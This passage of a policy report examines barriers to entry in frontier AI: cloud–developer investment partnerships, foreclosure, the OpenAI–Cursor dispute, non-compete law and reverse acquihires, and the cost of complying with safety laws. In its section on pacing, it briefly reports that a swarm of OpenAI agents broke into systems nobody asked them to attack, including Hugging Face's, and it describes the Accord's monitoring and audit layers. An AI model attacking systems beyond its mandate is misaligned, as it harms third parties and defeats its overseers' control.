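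Konwinski proposes a research commons, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies, where scientists could work on advanced models without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that it would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new model designs and safety methods that those companies might overlook. The commons would let more people study frontier systems, but would not necessarily increase the number of firms competing to sell them.

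### Entry in applications

A company can also enter the AI market without training a large model. It can rent or download one and build a product for accountants or hospitals. Bruegel reports that by April 2024 developers had put 159,000 specialised versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store. The barrier to entry was evidently low, but we can't infer much from that about how many entrants made money.

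Public compute would matter least for application companies, because they mainly need access to a good model at a good price. Cheaper training helps them indirectly by giving them more models to choose from. Gahntz expects application developers to do well if models become cheap and interchangeable, and to do poorly if a few large companies control the models or enter their markets. Suppliers of chips and computing gain in all four futures he describes.

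Competition among applications could improve safety where customers notice the faults, but it would do less about dangers in the underlying model. A thousand companies that build on the same three models can choose which one to use, but the models' developers make the safety decisions behind them.

### Companies missing from the data

All these measurements cover only companies that exist. Epoch can score a model only after its developer has released it and somebody has tested it, so its scores omit laboratories that have raised money but published nothing, and those that closed before their first release. None of the measurements include potential entrants that stayed out because they expected to lose money, like the one in Schmalensee's example.

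The current leaders' costs are also uncertain because Epoch's table gives no training-compute estimates for the record-setting models of 2026. The comparison between leaders and followers therefore relies on models from 2025. The index also excludes unreleased models that the leading companies use internally, so their lead could be longer than it appears.

The data also do not show why potential entrants stayed out of the market. Some may have failed to raise money or obtain chips. Others may have been able to get both but expected a price war, or decided that an application would be more profitable than a new model. A government could help those who lacked chips by financing data centres. This would attract few of those who expected a price war, because cheaper compute would also let incumbents cut their prices.

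## When an AI firm's suppliers and investors are also its rivals

An AI developer that cannot afford to build data centres can seek investment from companies that own them. Microsoft began financing OpenAI in 2019, and Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic in 2023. All three investors also build AI models, so each was helping to fund a competitor. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied the three partnerships and compiled the publicly reported amounts in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

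| Investor and developer | Investment | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | at least $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | at least $3bn |

Much of the money returns to the investor as payment for computing. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. If a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents to supply, Amazon pays out $4 billion, gets $4 billion back and spends $2.4 billion on the service, so its shares effectively cost $2.4 billion. The effective cost is higher if Amazon gives a discount, or if another customer would have bought the same computing at full price.

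One cloud company told the press that separate teams had negotiated its investment and the cloud contract. Internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one put the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal. Another noted that the risk was small, because it could resell the equipment or keep it for its own use if the developer ran out of money.

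The investors also obtained rights over the developers' business. The FTC staff found the following, though not every partnership included all of them:

- a share of the developer's value or profits (Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and press reports put a cap of $92 billion on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI)
- a share of the revenue from the developer's models
- some influence, through consultation, advance notice of important decisions or, in Microsoft's case until 2024, an observer's seat on OpenAI's board
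- exclusive or equal treatment, such as a promise that new models would reach the investor's cloud as soon as the developer's own service
- access to models, training methods and source code, in some cases with the right to sell products that use them
- confidential figures on customers, revenue and finances

In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". The developers received discounted computing, help from the cloud companies' engineers and a way to reach business customers.

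Some of these terms could make it harder to delay a release for safety. A developer that had promised its partner equal treatment could not try a new model on its own customers for a month before offering it through the partner's cloud. A large spending commitment, such as Anthropic's to Amazon, which averaged $800 million a year, also gives a developer a reason to start earning from a model soon after training it.

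### What the FTC staff established

The FTC sent orders to the five companies in January 2024 under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers for a study. Its staff read public material and what the companies supplied up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and figures before publication, so a reader often learns that "at least one" partnership had a certain clause but not which one.

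The staff thought that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit the computing power it sold to other developers. In 2023, one such company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. This is evidence of a shortage, but not of a refusal to deal with rivals, because a cloud company with no investments in AI might also have favoured long-term customers.

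There is better evidence that developers became tied to their partners. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Amazon's AI chips need their own software, and Amazon does not supply the chips to other companies' data centres. A developer that built its systems around them would have to rewrite part of its software to leave Amazon's cloud.

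The staff also worried that investors could use what they learned to compete with their partners. In one document, a cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Another document mentioned the risk of "cloning" a partner's research. Neither document shows that an investor took customers from its partner this way.

The FTC staff did not claim to have proved harm to competition, and said that a full assessment would need evidence from companies outside the partnerships, which they did not have. FTC chair Lina Khan went further in the press release, saying that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported the study only in part.

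### When refusing a rival pays

Foreclosure is a supplier's or owner's use of its position to deny rivals an input or a route to customers. Suppose that a cloud company owns part of a developer, and a start-up with a competing model asks to rent chips. If the cloud company refuses, it loses the profit on that sale, M. The start-up may find chips elsewhere, so the refusal keeps it out of the market only with probability q. If it does stay out, the developer earns extra profit, G, and the cloud company receives a share of that, s. Refusal therefore pays if:

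q × s × G > M

The figures in the table are invented. In each case, G is $1 billion.

| Case | q | s | Expected gain | M | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's model, chips available | 0.5 | 0.3 | $150m | $200m | Sell |
| Partner's model, chip shortage | 0.8 | 0.3 | $240m | $20m | Refuse |
| Cloud company's own model | 0.5 | 1 | $500m | $200m | Refuse |
| Own model, many other suppliers | 0.1 | 1 | $100m | $200m | Sell |

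A chip shortage makes refusing to supply a start-up more attractive to a cloud company, because the start-up has fewer alternatives and the cloud company loses little when another customer will take the chips. A shortage also gives honest suppliers a reason to turn start-ups away, which makes foreclosure hard to prove.

The gain shrinks if there are many developers. If the start-up's customers instead spread evenly across five incumbents, the partner would get only a fifth of them. The cloud company would give up the whole sale, while the other four developers would get most of the benefit.

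A supplier can also weaken a rival start-up without refusing to sell to it, by charging more, delivering late or keeping the best version for itself. The supplier then keeps some of the profit it would lose by refusing. The start-up may survive, but with higher costs or a worse product.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is an AI tool for writing software that offers models from several developers. In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed to work with Cursor and obtained an option to buy it for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then.

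OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also felt a new responsibility for how Astra, its next model, would be used. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners.

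The refusal had little chance of working as foreclosure. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of its traffic. Anthropic promised more computing for its own models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* explains that users could still reach OpenAI's models with their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The value of q in the formula was therefore close to zero. OpenAI stood to gain because it offers its own coding tools, but it could not have expected to drive SpaceX out of the market.

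OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, under stronger rules on using the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

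OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. If the new rules prevent misuse, the dispute may simply have been about trust, as OpenAI said.

SpaceX could have practised foreclosure in the other direction by removing rival models from Cursor to promote xAI's Grok. But Anthropic's Claude accounted for a large share of Cursor's usage, and customers who preferred it might have left. SpaceX would have damaged a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

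A smaller company might have fared worse. SpaceX had data centres, money and a popular product to bargain with, and could wait three months for a settlement. A start-up that depended on one developer for most of its service might not survive three months of doubt about its supply. If the supplier can cancel after a change of owner, the start-up is also worth less to the supplier's rivals, because a buyer cannot be sure of keeping the models that attracted customers.

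Safety concerns make these cases harder to judge. A developer with a dangerous model ought to refuse customers it does not trust, but it can also give that reason when it wants to hurt a competitor. A regulator could ask whether the developer refuses other customers with similar records, and whether it would accept outside monitoring instead of refusing service.

### Bans on training rival models

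Musk has admitted that xAI trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. OpenAI regards this as a breach of its terms and says that xAI's own terms are similar. It has also accused DeepSeek of distillation.

A ban on such copying protects a developer's investment in training. Without one, a follower could buy millions of answers from a model for much less than the model cost to produce, use them to train a similar model, and sell it at a lower price. The leader would then have less reason to pay for its next model. But the ban also makes catching up more expensive, especially for newcomers that lack the compute for large training runs and so need distillation more than incumbents do.

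OpenAI's ban on distilling its models most restricts the companies that obey it. xAI had billions of dollars and distilled the models anyway. A small company that followed the terms would be at a disadvantage against both OpenAI and xAI.

Investors in an AI developer may be able to buy the right to train their own models on its output. The FTC staff found that at least one cloud company had gained access to its partner's model output through its investment and planned to train its own models on it. The company expected this to speed up its development work. Other developers deny their customers this means of catching up.

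### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open-weight models. The site holds more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all model builders and support other companies' chips. Critics replied that Nvidia could still arrange for the models to run fastest on its own chips. This would foreclose rival chipmakers such as AMD and Broadcom by giving them worse service. Nvidia would lose some goodwill among the website's users, but extra chip sales might make up for it. Rivals could respond by writing better software themselves. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model to another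 site, but it would be harder to persuade Hugging Face's 18 million users to look for it there.

Nvidia has less reason to keep new AI developers out, because any of them might buy its chips. Its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic give it some reason to protect those two firms from new competitors, but only in proportion to its share of their profits.

Nvidia's sales methods may matter more to a newcomer than the website. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the US Department of Justice has examined whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If Nvidia did, a start-up that bought cheaper networking equipment elsewhere might have had to wait longer for the chips. The department has not accused Nvidia of this in court.

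### The case that partnerships let new firms in

OpenAI and Anthropic were entrants when they signed these deals. The reported investments come to $24.3 billion, and the FTC staff acknowledged that cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for both developers. A cloud company can also take risks that a bank might not, because it can use the data centre for other customers if the start-up fails, whereas a bank has to find a buyer.

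The developers have since become less dependent on any one partner. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Oracle now supplies OpenAI with computing at a site in Abilene, and Amazon offers OpenAI's models on its cloud. Anthropic uses Amazon's computing but also rents from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, so four months' rent would exceed the $4 billion it promised Amazon over five years.

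Owning shares in a rival can also make an investor less eager to harm it. If Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic and took a customer from it worth $100 in profit to either company, Google would lose $10 on its shares and gain $90 overall. The stake would make Google slightly more willing to let Anthropic succeed, but it would also slightly weaken competition between them.

These partnerships helped two companies reach the frontier, but they are weaker evidence about the next entrant's prospects, because the FTC studied only developers that had found a partner. A deal that helps one company enter could make entry harder for later ones, since a cloud company that already owns part of a successful developer has less to gain from financing another and may have promised its best chips to the first. Anthropic has several suppliers, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Amazon,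 Google and SpaceX all sell models that compete with its own.

### Where the competition inquiries stand

The Department of Justice began investigating Nvidia under President Biden and sent it a subpoena in 2024. In September 2026, The Indian Express described the case as having produced no result, but NDTV's later article *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* shows that it was still active. Officials had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". Such investigations often take years, and this one may end without a lawsuit.

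Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies that control important inputs might protect themselves by restricting access. Kirkwood (2025) reports in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* that the authority had taken no formal action by December 2025 but planned to keep watching the market for AI chips.

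The European Union has also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's business practices. French officials raided the company's offices in September 2023, and in a later market study they raised concerns about its investments in cloud companies that specialise in AI. Kirkwood judged in late 2025 that such efforts had largely stalled, and that governments eager to build AI infrastructure with Nvidia might hesitate to pursue them. The Hugging Face purchase, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027, could soon test that judgement.

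## How hiring deals, pay and contracts hold on to researchers

A newcomer that has raised money and obtained chips still needs people who know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already work for its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports on an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan writes that only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve frontier models.

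### Know-how that nobody has written down

Research papers rarely list the methods that failed or explain what to do when a training run on 50,000 chips goes wrong in its third week. An engineer who has seen the fault before might recognise it in an hour, while a team without that experience might need a week, which would cost $16.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Economists call such knowledge tacit, because people learn it by doing the work and pass it on by working together.

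Companies have also begun to publish less of their research. By April 2025, DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to Financial Times reporting that Nolan cites. A rival that cannot read about a method can still hire someone who has used it, so secrecy makes researchers more valuable to competitors. It may also make them more willing to leave. Researchers at Zeki think the new rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish.

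Most jobs at a frontier developer do not require this experience. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists the payments company Stripe among the main sources of recruits to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A new developer can therefore hire many of its engineers from ordinary software companies. It will struggle to recruit the few people who have led large training projects, and they tend to prefer employers with plenty of compute.

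### How pay and contracts bind

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments. Researchers who leave lose their unvested shares. Suppose a company grants a researcher $4 million of shares over four years, and the company's value triples in the first year. The unvested three-quarters are now worth $9 million. A rival has to beat that to hire the researcher, although the employer originally valued the same three years of work at $3 million in shares. A start-up whose shares have a one-in-five chance of being worth anything would have to offer shares worth $45 million if it succeeds, just to match the $9 million on average.

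Shares retain researchers best while the share price is rising. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that one attraction of OpenAI and Anthropic was the chance to own shares before those companies went public. Once shares have vested, researchers can leave without losing them, and those who can sell may have enough money to start a competitor.

Some employers add retention grants, extra shares or cash for people who agree to stay for a set period. Offering them fairly can be expensive. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at rival companies, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. If ten of a company's 1,000 researchers each had an offer worth an extra $5 million, matching those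 offers would cost $50 million, but giving everyone the same rise would cost $5 billion.

Confidentiality terms let researchers change jobs but forbid them to take code, documents or unpublished results. The boundary between a company's secrets and a person's skill is unclear, because researchers cannot choose to forget which experiments failed. A former employer may sue the new one, and a start-up may be unable to afford a legal defence even if it would win.

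Non-compete clauses forbid people to join or start a competing business for some time after they leave, often without pay. A long notice period has much the same effect, but the researcher stays on the payroll. If the employer tells them to stay at home during that period, they are on garden leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes non-competes lasting months, and a full year of paid garden leave for some senior researchers. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a researcher could miss about seven new record-holders during a year away.

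### Non-compete law in California, Britain and the United States

California bans non-competes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. A researcher could leave one company and start at the other within days, but would lose any unvested shares.

In Britain, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). But the loser in court generally pays the winner's costs, so employees may obey a clause that a judge would reject. About five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically lasting around six months. Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* adds that the law sets no maximum length and does not require employers to pay people while the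 clause keeps them out of work.

The Department cites a 2019 study in which stronger enforcement of non-competes made employees more likely to stay, especially in knowledge-intensive work, and less likely to join young start-ups. Enforcement may also have a benefit. In other research, firms gave 14 percent more training where courts enforced non-competes to an average degree than where courts did not enforce them at all. These results cover many industries, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

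In October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to stop non-competes from hindering start-ups' hiring. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the government has not chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, and will give details in early 2027. Previous governments considered reform in 2016, 2020 and 2023 without passing a law, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). Some employers responded to the 2023 proposal by lengthening notice periods. A ban on non-competes alone might therefore change little for a DeepMind researcher on a year's garden leave. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggests the government might limit notice periods too.

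The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The FTC issued a rule in 2024 that would have prohibited nearly all of them, but federal courts found that the rule was arbitrary and exceeded the agency's powers, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FTC stopped defending the rule in September 2025, according to another firm, Paul, Weiss, and removed it from the federal regulations in February 2026. State law now determines whether a non-compete is enforceable, although the FTC can still challenge individual employers. Linklaters expects the agency to concentrate on health care.

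A researcher's freedom to leave therefore depends heavily on where the job is. In Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, the ban on non-competes in 2025 covered only employees who earned less than about $123,000, well below what a leading AI researcher earns.

### How Microsoft hired Inflection's team

A large company can also hire the leaders of a start-up and license its technology, with the start-up's consent, without buying it. This is called a reverse acquihire. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022, and the company had its own AI models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their colleagues.

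The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sets out the agreements behind the move:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, with Suleyman becoming head of its consumer AI business.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to all Inflection's intellectual property relevant to AI models and chatbots.
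- Inflection and its shareholders took a payment in return for giving up any claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and relaxed the restrictions on how it could use the money.
- Some of the departing employees would help Inflection with technical problems for a while.

The CMA removed the prices from its published decision. Digitpatrox's *CMA clears Microsoft of anti-competitive behavior with Inflection AI 'arrangements'* gives a reported total of about $650 million, though the site appears to have taken the story from elsewhere.

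Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit, and that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. A small start-up that wanted the same people would have struggled to pay for that protection, so confidentiality rules probably restrict small recruiters more than large ones.

Inflection kept Pi, its models and the right to license them to others, but its new staff needed help from people who now worked for Microsoft. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI to businesses, and by August 2024 it was limiting free users' messages to save computing capacity.

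### How the CMA treated the deal

The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. Microsoft argued that it had merely recruited workers. Each employee had resigned individually, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Microsoft compared the staff and the licence to equipment that anyone could buy.

The CMA disagreed, because Microsoft had gained a team that already shared projects and methods, which it could not have assembled by hiring people one at a time. AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, and the rights to an existing model lose their value unless a capable team keeps developing it. The CMA therefore concluded that acquiring a team and its know-how could count as a merger even without other assets.

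The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection's British turnover was too low to qualify, so the CMA used shares of visits to chatbot websites instead. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft, ChatGPT and Inflection together had 60–70 percent of British visits in February 2024, far above the 25 percent threshold, although Inflection accounted for at most five percentage points.

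In September 2024, the CMA cleared the deal. Pi had few users and had failed to keep its audience growing, and competitors could easily copy its distinctive features. None of the potential business customers who had looked at Inflection's models found them more attractive than the alternatives. Inflection was therefore not putting much pressure on its rivals and seemed unlikely to do so later.

The decision means that companies can't avoid a British merger review by hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company. It gives less guidance on what the CMA could do about a harmful deal. A regulator can't order researchers to return to their old jobs the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

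Such deals may even encourage entry. Suppose a new AI developer would cost investors $500 million and have a one in ten chance of becoming worth $3 billion. Investors would get back $300 million on average, so they would not invest. If a large company would pay $400 million for the team whenever the venture failed, the average return would rise to $660 million. More start-ups would be funded, but nine out of ten teams would end up at a large company. Some founders might also accept an offer when they could have succeeded on their own.

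### Similar deals and later departures

Google made a similar agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for $2.7 billion. It obtained a non-exclusive licence and hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google researchers. Shazeer went on to co-lead Google's Gemini models. Nolan reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, so even a deal of that size kept him at Google for less than two years.

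In July 2025, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company within days. Customers could keep using the product, but it no longer had its original leaders.

A month earlier, Meta invested about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Scale supplied training data to several AI developers, and Google and OpenAI reportedly reduced their business with it after the deal. Like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, the deal tied a supplier to a competitor of its customers.

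Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, lost important staff without selling its technology. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, went to Meta that October, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company still released a model that July, about nine months behind the frontier, though the departures may have made it harder to catch up.

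### Researchers who start their own companies

The same freedom to leave has let researchers found some of the strongest entrants. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has since led Epoch AI's index three times. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell no products until it had built a safe superintelligent system. The company raised billions of dollars, but co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in 2025.

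Researchers have also left DeepMind to start companies. David Silver, who led much of its work on game-playing AI, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three well-known colleagues left to form Discovery Loop.

Famous researchers can evidently raise money before they have a product, so experience, itself a barrier to entry, also helps them overcome the capital barrier. Their fundraising only partly overcomes that barrier. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover about eight days of OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026.

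### Who moves where

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) calculated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI.

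Differences in size could explain part of the gap in the ratios. If one developer has 4,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2 percent of each group move to the other every year, 80 people go one way and 10 go the other. The ratio is eight to one even though both groups are equally likely to leave. SignalFire itself notes that some imbalance is expected between a fashionable start-up and a larger, older organisation.

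Zeki's more recent figures show that DeepMind has become less able to hold on to researchers. It hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired three for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Zeki relies on public information and may miss some people, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall at DeepMind.

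Three in five of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three well-funded competitors, with 25 percent going to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Researchers change jobs often, but a newcomer that wants to hire them has to compete with companies that can offer both high pay and enormous amounts of compute.

### What safety researchers can do by leaving

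Zeki's figures do not show how many of these people worked on safety, but safety researchers generally have the same kinds of contract as their colleagues. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. A British researcher with a long non-compete might have been unable to work for another developer until the dispute was over.

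Pay can discourage protest. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company and threatened to take back vested shares from those who refused. It dropped the terms after they became public. Unvested shares still give employees a reason to avoid conflict. A safety delay that reduced a company's value by 5 percent would cost a researcher with $10 million of its shares $500,000.

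A threat to resign works only if the resignations would cost the employer more than giving in. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million by skipping three months of tests, and ten safety researchers threaten to leave if it does. If replacing each of them would cost $2 million, the company loses $20 million and still gains by skipping the tests. But if 20 engineers who train its models would also leave, and each would cost $5 million to replace, the total rises to $120 million and the company is better off running the tests. Safety researchers therefore have much more influence if the people who build the models agree with them.

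Researchers' threats to leave are more believable when a rival is willing to replace the shares they would lose. A company with no rivals could assume that most of them would stay, so market concentration could weaken safety in this way, even if it also reduced the pressure to release models quickly. Researchers can also object without leaving, as some have in a public letter on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development.

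Researchers who leave a company may not make it safer. If the ones most worried about safety go, the remaining staff are less likely to object to the next risky release. The new employer gains the departing researchers' skills, and the public benefits if safety methods spread between companies. But someone who knows how to test a frontier model usually also knows something about how to build one, so the move can also help a rival advance faster.

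Employers may respond to these departures by telling their staff less. The Department for Business and Trade expects some companies to restrict internal information sharing if Britain bans non-competes. That would protect trade secrets, but it could particularly harm safety work, because safety researchers have to examine what other teams are building.

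## Whether safety rules and slowdown agreements keep new firms out

Chips, money and experienced researchers would be scarce under any law, but safety rules can add another barrier to entry. A developer has to write a risk policy, test its model and record incidents whether it serves a thousand people or a hundred million.

If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on it, and a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent. If the two sell similar products at similar prices, the start-up would have much less left to spend on its next model.

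Whether a $10 million compliance cost would keep a company out depends on its other costs. OpenAI planned to spend 5,000 times as much on compute in 2026, so the cost would make little difference to a company that could compete at that level. It would matter more to a company behind the frontier, because a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's costs about $13 million at rental prices, and compliance would increase that by three-quarters. Fixed compliance costs are therefore a greater barrier to low-budget followers than to would-be leaders, unless the law exempts the followers.

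### What the laws require, and of whom

Lawmakers can exempt small firms by setting a threshold for revenue, training compute or both.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations of training compute | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; above the threshold, also risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity |
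| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with stricter duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | A public report on each new model and reports of serious incidents; for the larger companies, also a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours and registration with a new state office |

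Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Each state with separate forms and deadlines adds a fixed cost, unless its rules are similar enough to the others that one set of documents satisfies them all. New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's.

The European law applies to smaller companies than the other laws do. Even a start-up with no revenue has to document a general-purpose model that it offers in the EU, although open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, for which a $10 million programme would cost at most 2 percent of revenue. Those two laws probably do little to keep newcomers out.

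The exemptions also leave gaps in safety coverage. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5's training compute is above the European threshold but below the American one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model of about the same ability, falls below both. A compute threshold therefore exempts companies that have learned to catch up using less compute. The European Commission can close part of this gap by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

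Revenue thresholds miss well-funded companies that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could spend billions of dollars on training and never become subject to the stricter duties in California's law.

### The pacing proposal and the White House Accord

None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its models. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

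Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. He compares this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Amodei said that pacing meant only taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training.

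The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, addresses some of the same issues. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an outside auditor, and making an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method; instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

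The Accord places no duty on new companies, but its standards could still affect entry. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, or if large customers required the same audits, new companies would have to meet standards that six incumbents wrote to suit themselves.

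Embedded evaluators could be the most expensive part. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation. The yearly average of $200 million is nearly a fifth of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in its first round. But a company with fifty employees would need far fewer evaluators than a leading lab like Anthropic, so the figure is a poor guide to what a law would cost an entrant.

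President Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due in early February 2027.

### Amodei's outline for a law

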